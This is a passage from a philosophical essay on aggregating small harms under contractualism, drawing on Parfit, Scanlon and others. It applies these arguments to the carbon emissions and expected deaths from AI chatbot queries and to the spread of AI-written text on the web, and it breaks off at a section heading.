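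The million might do better if they could object before anyone knew who the one person would be. In a community of a million, each person would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting the year, which is worth about half a minute of expected life, whereas the other policy would almost certainly give each of them a whole minute. So everybody would have reason to agree to the minutes in advance, even if the choice were made only once. But if we already know that the one person is Maria, she can object that she is not taking part in a lottery and that she is the one who would lose the year.

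### Jack and the million

Parfit's Jack is in much the same position as Maria, and he has far more than a year at stake. Parfit gives two versions of the case. In both, Jack and the others are 25 and have conditions that will shorten their lives.

In one version, Jack will die at 30 and the others at 70 without treatment. Doctors can give Jack another forty years or each of the others another five. Strict pairwise comparison favors Jack however many others there are. Parfit found that too extreme for very large numbers, but he thought it fairly plausible to treat Jack rather than twenty or even more of the others. He based this on the fact that Jack would otherwise die forty years younger than they will, rather than on pairwise comparison.

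In the other version, everyone will die at 30 unless doctors intervene. The doctors can either let Jack live to 70 or let him and a million others live to 35. If all these people could choose before learning which of them was Jack, each would choose between five more years for certain and a roughly one-in-a-million chance of forty more years, an expected gain of about 21 minutes.

Parfit thought giving people five years each would be better even if only six or seven people besides Jack received them. Seven people gain thirty-five years between them, exactly what Jack loses. Six gain only thirty, so a utilitarian who looked only at the total would treat only Jack. Parfit would still have given the six their five years each, because he also cared how evenly the years were spread.

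Because of cases like this, Parfit advised Scanlon to drop the individualist restriction. Each of the others could then argue on behalf of the whole group that they are as badly off as Jack and would together gain more than he would lose. To keep contractualism distinct from utilitarianism, Parfit proposed giving people stronger claims the worse off they are.

Giving priority to the worse off would help Jones in the transmitter room, since he is much worse off than the viewers, but a large enough audience would still outweigh his pain. If his being worse off makes his pain count ten times as much, it takes ten times as many viewers to outweigh it. Anyone who thinks that no number of viewers would be enough needs more than priority for the worse off.

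### Scanlon's revision

In the paper he presented at New York University in October 2025, Scanlon keeps the individualist restriction, "properly understood", despite Parfit's advice, and gives up strict pairwise comparison instead. By December 2026, the paper did not appear to have come out in a journal or to have drawn a published reply.

Scanlon had come to think that the strict comparison conflicts with contractualism itself. People are supposed to justify principles by taking everyone's reasons into account, but someone who looks only at the strongest opposing reason ignores the rest. His 1998 argument that numbers can break ties was an attempt to deal with this. If a rescuer can save either one stranger or two, he argued, one of the two could complain that her presence made no difference. The philosopher Michael Otsuka objected that neither of the two had a sufficient reason of her own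 to reject a principle permitting the rescuer to save the one, and Scanlon now agrees.

His new argument begins with the fact that one person's reasons can add up. A father may want to stay at work and revise a paper, while his wife would like help and his daughter wants him to hear her music practice. Either reason to go home might be too weak alone, but together they may be enough.

Suppose the tide is rising, and a rescuer can reach either a rock with one stranger on it or a rock with several. The one stranger could not reasonably reject a principle that lets the rescuer save the several. She has to take each of their reasons into account, and as considerations *for her*, those reasons add up. Her wish to live counterbalances the equal wish of one person in the group, but nothing counterbalances the wishes of the rest. The rescuer may therefore save the larger group.

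It is harder to show that the rescuer *must* save the larger group. Suppose A, B and C are on one rock and W, X, Y and Z are on the other, and consider a principle that lets the rescuer save the three. W wants to reject it. The reasons of A, B and C add up against her rejecting it, but she can't add the reasons of X, Y and Z to her own, because they aren't hers. She seems to have only one reason against their three, and X, Y and Z are each in the same position.

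Scanlon's solution is to consider the consequences of rejecting the principle. A, B and C would die, but X, Y and Z would live. The three reasons on each side balance, so nothing opposes W's own reason, which is sufficient for rejecting the principle. The same is true of X, Y and Z, so a rescuer who saved the smaller group would wrong W, X, Y and Z.

Scanlon acknowledges that this leaves an asymmetry. Different people's reasons *against* rejecting a principle add up, because the person who wants to reject it has to consider them all. Reasons *for* rejecting it don't add up, because each person has only her own. Other people on her side can make objecting less of a burden for her, but they can't make her objection stronger.

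### A million minutes under the new test

Let us apply this to a single choice between a year for Maria and a minute for each of a million others, and suppose that 600,000 people's minutes are enough to counterbalance one person's year. Luis, one of the million, wants to reject a principle that gives Maria the year. Her year counts against rejecting it. But rejecting it would also give the other 999,999 people their minutes, and 600,000 of those counterbalance her year. Luis's own minute is a slight reason to reject the principle, but no opposing reason remains, so he can reasonably reject it.

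Maria cannot reject the opposite principle, which gives the minutes to the million. Their reasons add up, and 600,000 of them counterbalance her year, which leaves another 400,000 in their favor. The million should therefore get their minutes, even if the choice never comes up again and nobody takes turns.

If it took two million minutes to counterbalance a year, Maria would win. The result depends on how many minutes it takes, and Scanlon, who works out his argument only for equal stakes, does not say. He also does not say that a person with a minute at stake could reject a principle that gives somebody else a year, and a contractualist might think a minute too slight for that even when nothing opposes it.

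With a suitable rate, the new test can also handle Jack's case. If seven people's gains of five years counterbalance the thirty-five years he would lose, an eighth person can object to treating only Jack. Contractualists could then agree with Parfit about the million, though not yet about the six, without letting anyone object on behalf of a group.

The asymmetry matters most when nobody has a reason of her own to object. Luis can object because he would lose a minute. But if one more torturer pressing the button really made no difference to anyone's pain, no victim would have even a tiny objection to that press, and the presence of other victims could not give her one.

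*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, a draft by the philosopher Patrick Wu, identifies a gap in the idea of counterbalancing. Most of us would rather give Alice $1,000 than Carol $900. We would also rather give Bob and Carol $900 each than Alice $1,000. If $900 counterbalances $1,000, we have no reason to prefer Alice to Carol. If it doesn't, nothing cancels out in the choice between Alice and the other two, so the argument doesn't support helping Bob and Carol. The draft directs this objection at Frances Kamm and Rahul Kumar, from whom Scanlon took the idea.

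Scanlon might answer that Bob's $900 reduces the cost of Carol's objection without removing it. That would offset most of Alice's $1,000, and Carol's own $900 would easily exceed the remaining $100. But this answer treats reasons as amounts to be subtracted from one another, and the draft argues that someone who keeps subtracting is really adding. To find out whether an atlas weighs more than a backpack, a cat and a dog together, we can add up the three weights or subtract them one at a time from the atlas's weight. Subtracting 600,000 minutes from Maria's year, one person's minute at a time, is likewise hard to distinguish from adding the minutes up.

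Scanlon accepts that his revision brings contractualism closer to utilitarianism. But he thinks a deep difference remains, because a utilitarian wants the largest total well-being, however it is distributed, whereas a contractualist still asks what each person could object to.

### Which small reasons count

Scanlon still thinks the rescuers should free Jones, but he can no longer use strict pairwise comparison to prevent the viewers' combined claims from outweighing Jones's. He relies instead on the claim that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision.

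Scanlon admits that he has no general account of when numbers are relevant. He does not think it depends only on the size of each person's loss. A television company shutting down its transmitter for routine maintenance should choose a time when few people are watching, so the number of viewers is relevant. Each viewer would lose the same thing in the choice about Jones, the technician in severe pain, but there the numbers aren't relevant. Scanlon's explanation is that the company has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match and would normally owe it to them. Jones's pain cancels that obligation, so the viewers have no claims of that kind to add up.

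It is unclear what this implies for Maria. Scanlon doubts that we must count a stranger's momentary enjoyment when deciding whether to relieve someone's great pain. But a minute of life is a small amount of the very thing Maria wants, and Parfit's repeated choice shows that such minutes can come to matter more than a year. If a stranger's minute is relevant, we need to know how many such minutes outweigh Maria's claim, and if it isn't, Maria wins however many strangers there are. Scanlon calls relevance "broadly speaking a moral question" and concedes that this weakens his explanation of right and wrong. He sees no circularity if contractualism itself can settle what is relevant, which he thinks it can do in Jones's case but perhaps not in general.

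Other philosophers do consider the size of each claim. On the relevance view, also called partial aggregation, we may add up small claims only when they compete with claims that are not much larger. Wu argues in *Aggregation and Reductio* that we should save a million people from quadriplegia rather than save one person's life, because the harms are close enough to compare, but that we should save one person's life rather than cure any number of headaches.

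Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, offers a rationale for the relevance view that starts from justification to individuals. Van Gils, in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, argues that Scanlon's followers could adopt a version of the view or a mixed solution that puts no limit on aggregation. But if a minute is too small to count against a year, anyone who applies the relevance view to each choice separately will favor the single person every time, and Parfit's million people will again each lose eleven months.

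### Three choices on six islands

The philosopher Joe Horton has argued that repeated choices cause trouble for the relevance view even when nobody takes turns. His original examples involve risk. Most of us think we may cure someone's headache even if this exposes a stranger to a tiny chance of death, as people do when they drive out to buy a friend some aspirin. If we do this often enough, somebody will almost certainly die so that many headaches can be cured, a trade the relevance view forbids.

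Wu shows that the problem arises without any risk. In Wu's example, six islands have separate populations, and on each of three days we can help one of two islands. We know in advance that we will face all three choices. Wu assumes that arms are close enough to lives for twenty arms to outweigh one life, that fingers are close enough to arms for twenty fingers to outweigh one arm, and that no number of fingers can outweigh a life.

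| Day | One island | The other island | What the relevance view favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | 1 life |

By Wednesday evening, we have saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. If we had made the opposite choice each day, we would have saved two lives, 80 arms and 3,200 fingers, twice as much of everything. Anyone who holds the relevance view would have taken the larger package if someone had offered us the two in a single choice.

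The answer to Parfit's repeated choice does not work here, because each islander is affected by only one of our choices and so has no series of losses to add up. In Parfit's case, each of the million people could point to hundreds of thousands of lost minutes.

Wu defends the relevance view by distinguishing two ways of thinking about choices over time. We can judge each choice by how it affects people, or we can compare all the possible sequences of choices and pick one with the best results. If we judge each choice separately, it is unclear why the people whose fingers are at risk later in the week should give us any reason to act on Monday, since nothing we do that day will help or harm them. The contradiction arises only if we insist on thinking in both ways.

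Conflicts of this kind also arise outside the relevance view. Suppose a machine gives a person shocks, and she gets $10,000 each time she raises their strength by one barely noticeable step. Every step looks worth taking. But after a thousand steps she has $10 million and is in excruciating pain, and she would have done better to refuse the whole series.

Horton objects to both ways of thinking. If we judge one choice at a time, we should save only half as many people over three days as we would if we could do it all on Monday, which seems absurd. If we judge the whole sequence, what we ought to do on Monday depends on whether we expect to live until Wednesday, so a rescuer with a weak heart might have to save the arms and a healthy one the lives. Wu replies that each objection assumes the way of thinking that the other attacks. That is a fair point about the structure of Horton's argument,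 but it doesn't make either result easier to accept.

Wu also suggests that perhaps we should consider the whole series of choices when they affect the same people repeatedly, and take the choices one at a time when they affect each person only once. This suits contractualists well, because they already let a person add up her own losses but not other people's. On this view, Parfit's million people would each get their 1.9 years. The islanders would get one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, although the rescuers could have saved twice as many of each.

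## The emissions of one AI query, and of all of them

Parfit's million people each lost a minute of life at a time. An answer from an AI chatbot does far less harm. Producing it takes a little electricity, and power stations supplying that electricity emit a little carbon dioxide (CO2), which keeps the climate very slightly warmer for centuries. On middling assumptions, one short answer takes about a hundredth of a second in total from other people's lives. But a single company can produce billions of answers a day, and it is less clear whether the company can excuse all of them by pointing out how little harm each one does.

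### From watt-hours to deaths

Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, less than a television uses in nine seconds, and emitted 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent. Few companies have published anything comparable. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, gathered 134 estimates from 13 sources and adjusted them to cover both the servers and building overheads such as cooling. The resulting figure for a short chat answer is 0.34 Wh, with a range from 0.16 to 0.99.

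Other uses take much more energy. Bahi gives figures of 4.7 Wh for a reasoning answer, in which the model works through a problem at length before replying, and about 150 Wh for a task given to a coding agent, a program that plans, writes and runs code over many steps.

The agent figure comes from one heavy user, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who analyzed eight weeks of his own logs in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls to the model and used about 170 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Most of the processing went into the agent rereading its working memory at every step, and the text it wrote was about 0.4 percent of the total. No AI company says how much energy its models need for this rereading, so the true figure could be from 60 to 290 Wh per prompt.

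At the American grid's average of 341 grams of CO2 per kWh, a short answer emits about 0.12 grams. Google's own figure is a quarter of that, partly because the company used market-based accounting (Mytton, *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*), which gives a company credit for the clean power it buys under contract. On the average American grid, Google's 0.24 Wh would emit 0.08 grams.

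The last step is to estimate how many deaths the carbon causes. In *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon*, Bressler (2025) added a small pulse of CO2 to a model of the climate and economy and counted the extra deaths in each country up to 2300. On average, 7,309 tonnes of CO2 cause one premature death. This estimate accounts for people becoming less vulnerable to heat as they get richer.

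| | Electricity | CO2 | How many of these cause one death, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.12 g | 63 billion |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1.6 g | 4.6 billion |
| Task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 51 g | 143 million |
| Typical user's year of short answers | 0.45 kWh | 155 g | 47 million |
| Hausfather's year of agent use | 1,100 kWh | 370 kg | 20,000 |

The typical user in the table sends about 1,300 messages a year. That is the average if roughly 700 million users send 18 billion messages a week, figures that Panto attributes to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The estimate of a hundredth of a second depends on a guess that each victim loses twenty years of life.

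### How far the total moves

Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* gives OpenAI's latest official count as more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. If each got a short answer, answering a year of messages would use 310 million kWh and emit about 106,000 tonnes of CO2. At Bressler's rate, those emissions would eventually kill about 14 people.

That number is very uncertain. The table below changes one assumption at a time.

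| Assumption | Deaths from one year of messages |
|---|---|
| Starting point, as above | 14 |
| Each message emits 0.03 g, as Google reported for its own prompts | 4 |
| Each message uses 0.6 Wh, including a share of developing the model | 26 |
| One message in ten needs a reasoning answer | 33 |
| One message in a hundred starts an agent task | 78 |
| People stay as vulnerable to heat as they are now | 42 |
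| Bressler's 2021 central estimate | 24 |
| Bressler's 2021 low estimate | −18 |
| Bressler's 2021 high estimate | 72 |

The 0.6 Wh figure comes from *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky 2026). The last three rows use *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler 2021), which counts only deaths from temperature up to 2100. Its low estimate is negative, meaning that an extra tonne would prevent more of these deaths than it caused. With strong climate policy, its central estimate falls by about half, because each extra bit of warming does less damage in a cooler world. *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming* (Parncutt 2019) uses a much rougher method and estimates one death per 1,000 tonnes of carbon burned. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of CO2, so this rule implies about 29 deaths from the year of messages.

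The number of messages is probably out of date too. Sacra reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

How people use AI could matter more than any of this. If a billion people each got twenty short answers a day, those answers would cause about 116 deaths a year. If each person also gave an agent ten tasks a day, the total would rise to nearly 26,000 deaths a year, and this use would take nearly as much electricity as all the world's data centers are expected to use in 2026. Bahi cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that servers built for AI will account for 31 percent of that 2026 total. At the American grid's average emissions rate, all AI use that year would produce about 60 million tonnes of CO2 and cause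 some 8,000 deaths.

### A drive on Sunday afternoon

Philosophers were arguing about the ethics of single emissions well before chatbots. In 2005 Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that nobody has a moral obligation to refrain from driving a gas-guzzling SUV on a Sunday just for fun. According to a College of Charleston teaching outline of his paper, he concedes that it may be morally better to stay at home and that people who often drive like this should perhaps feel ashamed, but he maintains that a single drive isn't immoral.

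Hausfather's comparisons imply that a typical American gasoline car emits about 0.4 kilograms of CO2 per mile. At that rate, a 25-mile drive emits about 10 kilograms, as much as 200 agent tasks or 86,000 short answers. If the emissions from that drive are too small to matter, then so are the emissions from one question to a chatbot.

The philosopher John Broome calls the view that one person's emissions do no harm "individual denialism". *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* (Broome 2024) summarizes a series of papers against it. They argue that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm, and that the harm is roughly proportional to the quantity emitted. By Bressler's estimate, the Sunday drive has about a 1 in 730,000 chance of causing a death. If a death takes away twenty years of life, the expected loss is about 14 minutes.

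Cullity (2019), in *Climate harms*, explains that denialism can seem plausible because people imagine that every extra molecule makes everyone worse off by an amount too small to notice. But a death can't be split into tiny harms to everyone. Either most emissions change nothing and a few set off an extra storm or epidemic, or the weather is so chaotic that a small emission may cause a storm or prevent one, with harm somewhat more likely than benefit. In both cases an emission has an expected harm, as one torturer's press did in Kagan's argument.

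Cullity estimates the harm from one person's lifetime emissions. Emissions up to about 2054 might cause 540,000 deaths a year for a thousand years, or 540 million in all. Someone in a high-emitting country contributes about one two-billionth of the total, and so accounts for roughly a quarter of a death, along with 290 cases of serious harm such as a lost livelihood. Cullity compares this with dumping toxic waste that carries the same risk, which would be very hard to justify. Bressler's 2021 paper uses a quite different method but has a similar figure for an average American, 0.29 deaths.

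Applied to a single chatbot answer, the same argument shows that Sinnott-Armstrong's excuse is false but barely changes the verdict. The answer does have an expected harm, but it is so small that almost any benefit outweighs it. Bressler also estimates the damage from a tonne of CO2 at $237 to $11,839, depending on how one values the lives and incomes of people in poor countries. Even at the top of that range, a short answer does about a seventh of a cent of damage, and an agent task does between one and sixty cents. A utilitarian would approve of most questions people put to chatbots, but would be less sure about running an agent for no good reason.

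Contractualists cannot add up the risk to different people, so they have even less basis for objecting to a single answer. If ten billion people shared the risk from one answer equally, each person's chance of dying would rise by about 1 in 630 billion billion, which is hard to call grounds for complaint.

Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, suggests that one short pleasure drive may be too small to register as harm, but it is part of a larger action, the driver's whole pattern of emissions over a year, which we can criticize. Spiekermann therefore thinks carbon is a poor example of a harm with imperceptible contributions. By contrast, a torturer who presses a button once in his life has no larger pattern of his own to criticize.

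For the typical chatbot user, regrouping changes very little. A year of short answers emits as much as driving 0.4 miles. Hausfather's year of agent use emits as much as driving about 920 miles, which is at least worth thinking about. Hausfather doesn't recommend guilt or abstinence, but distinguishes putting five agents on a hard research problem from using them to settle a bar bet.

### The whole series as one agent's doing

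At least three parties could be responsible for an answer: the user who asked for it, the model that generated it, and the company that decided to offer the service. We don't have to divide the emissions among them, and Parfit's example of the trapped miners suggests we shouldn't try, because shares of a result are a bad guide to what anyone should do. A contractualist can instead ask which principle would permit what each party does.

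As we have seen, the user bears little responsibility. The model's responsibility is harder to judge, because many people doubt that an AI model is an agent at all, or that copies of it running on thousands of machines would be a single agent. If they are a single agent, it can hardly be excused on the grounds that this reply makes no difference, because whatever leads it to reply this way leads it to reply the same way to many other people. A tendency to reason at length about questions that don't need it would multiply the energy used for each of those answers by about fourteen. But the model does not choose its power supply or decide how many chips to buy.

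The company does, and its decisions cover all the answers at once. It is much like a torturer in the Bad Old Days, who did all the turning himself, whereas each of the Harmless Torturers could at least say that the other 999 presses were outside his control. A company considering one answer cannot treat the day's other 2.5 billion as fixed, because it is deciding about those too. Unlike the people at the lake, it needs no authority to coordinate it, because it can change its own policy.

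Some of the emissions don't depend on any particular query. Google's total emissions rose by 18 percent in 2025, mostly because of the manufacture of chips, servers and other AI hardware, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). By Google's own breakdown, supply-chain emissions grew by 25 percent while emissions from operations fell by 2 percent (Brandt, *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, 2026). A user who doesn't ask a question saves the electricity, but the chip that would have processed it already exists. Not asking could reduce the number of chips only if it tipped a purchasing decision, whereas Google decides directly how many to buy.

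So the company can't excuse itself by saying that its act makes no difference, but it doesn't follow that any victim has a strong complaint against it. The old torturer's thousand turns all hurt the same person, while the company's emissions spread over the whole world and several centuries. Bressler estimates that 75 percent of the deaths will occur in Southern Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa, where about 3.3 billion people live. If they shared the risk equally, each would have roughly a 1 in 300 million chance of dying from the emissions of a year of ChatGPT messages.

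A contractualist has to decide whether the complaint is about the risk of death or about the deaths themselves. If it is about the risk, a woman in Dhaka who never uses a chatbot has a very weak complaint, and a user who would lose 1,300 answers a year under a ban probably has a stronger one. If it is about the deaths, about fourteen people lose their lives, while hardly any user would lose more than a convenience under a ban. When all the queries are counted, the harm consists of a few very large losses, but the benefits are still divided among a billion people, and a contractualist may not add them together.

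The second way of counting seems to rule out too much. Anything people do with fossil fuels on a large enough scale, including running buses and hospitals, will probably kill someone. A principle that forbade all of it would be terrible for everybody, including the woman in Dhaka. But she can object to how a company supplies its service without objecting to the service itself.

Hausfather estimates that largely clean electricity would cut the emissions from AI use by about 90 percent. If it cost five cents more per kWh, a typical user's queries would cost about two cents more a year, and Hausfather's own use of agents about $55 more. Saving two cents a year plainly doesn't justify letting people die, if we count deaths. But the comparison is closer if we count only the risk from this one company, because avoiding a 1 in 300 million risk is also worth very little.

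The woman in Dhaka has a stronger case if she objects to a general principle, such as "Anyone may burn fossil fuel when clean power would cost slightly more." All the emissions it permits affect her, so she may add them up, just as Ana added up her cents. On the same rough assumptions, a year of emissions from all the world's AI gives her a 1 in 540,000 chance of dying, and a year of all the world's CO2 emissions gives her a chance of about 1 in 900. A rule requiring clean power when it costs slightly more would remove only part of that risk, since some emissions are costly to avoid, but removing even a small part is worth far more than two cents. The principle would cover steelmakers and people who drive for pleasure as well as AI companies, which seems right.

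Some people who live near data centers have a more ordinary complaint. Ostrovsky describes how xAI, another AI company, put up gas turbines in Memphis to power its Colossus 1 data center. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, then spiked in nearby neighborhoods. Because these people breathe one company's exhaust every day, contractualists can take their side without the arithmetic above.

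### The excuses that remain

A company can still point out how small its share is. The 106,000 tonnes from a year of ChatGPT messages are about three millionths of the world's annual emissions, and Ostrovsky cites an estimate that all data centers together account for less than one percent. The company is in effect making the drivers' excuse on a larger scale, that it is only one contributor among many.

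This excuse has the same weakness as before, because Broome's point about proportionality applies to 106,000 tonnes as much as to one. The fourteen expected deaths still count even though other people's emissions cause millions more. We wouldn't accept the same excuse from a factory whose fumes killed fourteen people in a town where traffic killed a thousand.

The company might add that if it closed, its users would move to a rival and emit just as much. Budolfson defends the underlying principle that nobody has to do something they know to be both burdensome and futile, and uses it against both Broome and Sinnott-Armstrong. The company's reply is a fair answer to the view that one company should shut down alone. But a company that stays open and buys cleaner power does reduce emissions, since its users have no reason to leave unless the price rises a lot. If it would, the company can press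 for a standard that also binds its rivals, much as the people at the lake should have pressed for a ban.

Another defense is based on benefits. Brandt says nine Google products helped other people cut their emissions by an estimated 41 million tonnes in 2025, roughly three times what Google emitted by the measure it uses for its climate goals. At Bressler's rate, that cut would save about 5,600 lives, while the company's own emissions would cause about 1,900 deaths. A contractualist needn't reject this kind of reasoning outright, because CO2 mixes throughout the atmosphere, so avoiding a tonne in one place protects the same people who are endangered by a tonne emitted elsewhere.

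However, the nine products include thermostats, driving directions and maps of sites for solar panels. None of them is a chatbot, and they would save just as much if Google's chatbot did not exist. Google did well to make them, but their savings can't justify the chatbot's emissions.

The remaining defense is the benefit to users. This is a good defense of the service, since some people get real help from it with their health or work, but a much weaker one of running it on gas turbines, because users would get the same answers from cleaner power.

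### Victims who would not otherwise have existed

Bressler estimates that half the deaths from a tonne of CO2 will come more than a century after its emission. Almost none of those victims are alive yet, which is a problem for any theory that relies on their complaints.

More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week. It affects how they spend their evenings, and so, like Parfit's selfish energy policy, it changes which children are later born. After enough generations, perhaps nobody then alive would have existed if the service had never run. A woman who dies in a heatwave in 2180 could not then say that she would have lived longer without the chatbots of 2026, because without them she would never have been born.

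Parfit considered whether the people who would have been born under a better policy could object instead, and decided they could not, because they will never exist. So he relied on objections from people who do exist and have impartial reasons to care how things go.

This means giving up the impersonalist restriction, but Parfit expected the change to make little difference in other cases. Someone could still reject a principle that imposed a great burden on them, even if small benefits to very many others made the outcome better overall. He did not explain how to weigh the two kinds of objection when they conflict, as they would for Jones in the transmitter room if the audience were large enough.

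Scanlon has suggested a reply that keeps the restriction. He says the objections that count are those anyone would have "in virtue of being in a certain position", such as living with dangerous heat because of earlier people's policies. He admits he has no worked-out view of this. Martin's *Navigating Nonidentity* (2024) examines the fuller version by the philosopher Rahul Kumar, who compares the problem to employment. We can work out what an employer owes an employee without knowing who will get the job, and whoever gets it can complain if the employer falls short. Similarly, we can work out what emitters owe to a person living in 2180, and if they fall short, they wrong whoever is living then.

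Martin objects that the two cases differ. A real employee usually has the reasons we expect an employee to have, but the woman in 2180 lacks the reason we assigned to her position, because no better life was ever available to *her*. If we learned that an employee's reasons were quite different from those we had assumed, we should go by the employee's actual reasons. Contractualism requires us to justify policies to actual people, not to types of people. Martin also considers a version in which the woman herself objects that the policy is bad for people of her type, and argues that this doesn't fit Scanlon's theory either.

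Kumar is right that people have to deliberate about positions, since an executive choosing a power supply in 2026 can't know who will be alive in 2180. But the executive does know that whoever is alive then would probably not have existed if the company had chosen differently. Kumar needs a reason to ignore this, and the comparison with employment does not provide one. Broome avoids the problem by denying that we need to ask whether anyone in particular is better or worse off when we assess the morality of climate change, but a contractualist who agreed would give up much of what makes contractualism distinctive.

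Many of the victims are already alive, though, and can make the usual contractualist complaint. Bressler (2021) estimates that a million tonnes of CO2 emitted in 2020 will cause 226 deaths by 2100, only 5 of them from 2046 to 2050 and 40 from 2096 to 2100. Heat is most dangerous to the old, and someone who is 80 in 2100 was born in 2020. These people will exist whatever AI companies do now, and some of them would live longer if the power supply were cleaner.

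People not yet born will also be able to object to some emissions. If a company is still burning gas in 2060, a person born in 2050 will have the same complaint about it that a child in Dhaka has today. The woman who dies in 2180 can object to whatever companies emit during her lifetime, but not to what they emit now.

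## AI-written text in the shared supply of information

The carbon from an AI answer is the same whatever the answer is about. But people publish much of what AI models write, and others read and learn from it. If this text makes shared information worse, nearly everybody loses a little. The people killed by emissions have a strong objection, while someone who reads AI-written web pages may have only a very weak one, even if we count every page, and it isn't certain that she has lost anything.

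### How much of the web it is

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They ran the pages through AI detectors and corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before ChatGPT. They estimated that by August 2026, 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

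AI-written text is less common on well-known sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6 percent of pages in the top group, which includes Harvard and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 percent of pages in the bottom group, mostly the sites of small businesses, local organizations and individuals.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026. They used one of the same detectors as Visokay and colleagues, who put the share for English-language pages at 33 percent. The gap may be partly because Bestvater and colleagues reported what the detector flagged without correcting for what it missed. The safest estimate seems to be that between a tenth and a third of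 English pages were written at least partly with AI.

The share is higher among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, although the Pew Research Center notes that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at about 35 percent of newly published sites by mid-2025.

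### Accuracy and variety

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web had become worse as AI text spread. They sampled English text from the Internet Archive for each of 33 months, from August 2022 to May 2025, and checked whether months with more AI text also had more false claims or pages that were more alike.

To measure accuracy, they had an AI model pick out factual claims, which fifty people then checked against established sources. Months with more AI text did not have significantly more false claims, and the correlation was slightly negative. Writing styles did not become significantly more alike either. Yet in the team's surveys of Americans, 75 percent agreed that they were running into more false information as AI text spread, and 83 percent agreed that individual writing styles were disappearing.

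This is the best evidence that AI text has done little harm, but the test wasn't very sensitive. Each checker reviewed five articles, so together they covered at most 250, an average of fewer than eight per month. With only 33 months of data, a correlation must exceed about 0.34 to be statistically significant. The correlation for style was 0.24, which might well reflect a real effect.

Dolezal and colleagues found that pages became more alike in meaning. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between two AI-written pages was 0.070, 33 percent higher than the 0.053 for other pages. A reader would notice a much smaller change, because if 35 percent of new pages contain AI text, two picked at random will both contain it only about one time in eight. If a mixed pair is no more alike than two human-written pages, the average similarity across all pairs rises by only 4 percent.

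### Eight rivers in ten

The best-known evidence that AI models produce the same ideas comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured similarity with software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Different models' answers to the same request were 71 to 82 percent similar on average, whereas answers to unrelated requests were 10 to 20 percent similar. Answers to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two groups, the larger comparing time to a river and the smaller comparing it to a weaver.

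Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that two answers to the same request will look alike because they share a topic and a format. They measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs were still more than 80 percent similar, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The pairs from the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so shared topic and format do not explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, but they left open whether there is one.

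They also repeated the request about time with 15 newer models, and 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The models made three dozen other comparisons, including to a pickpocket and a glacier, but most of these were rare. So the two-group description was wrong, though the answers still varied little.

Neither team asked a matching group of people for metaphors. People may use rivers nearly as often as the models do, in which case AI has reduced variety for readers very little here.

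### Wikipedia's missing visitors

Sources that depend on human visitors have lost traffic, which is easier to measure. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) examines Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* reports that 60 percent of American adults read such summaries.

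Google introduced AI Overviews for everyone in the United States in May 2024, but did not make them standard in Germany or France that year. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan could therefore compare search visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with search visits to the same articles in German and French. Visits to the English articles fell by about 5 percent relative to both, which they estimate as a loss of 100 million visits a month. About 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if all the lost visits were American, American search visits fell by 12 to 14 percent.

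Some sites gain from the summaries. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention research by Zhang and colleagues on Reddit, a discussion site that has a data-sharing agreement with Google and that the summaries often link to. After the summaries appeared, more people commented on Reddit and the number of comments rose. People who search also save time, since they can often read the answer without opening a page.

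A site like Wikipedia needs volunteers as well as readers, and people who never visit are unlikely to start editing. Researchers found that after ChatGPT's release, Wikipedia articles that resembled its output lost more readers than other articles did, but they found only weak evidence of a fall in editing.

### A mechanism is not yet a harm

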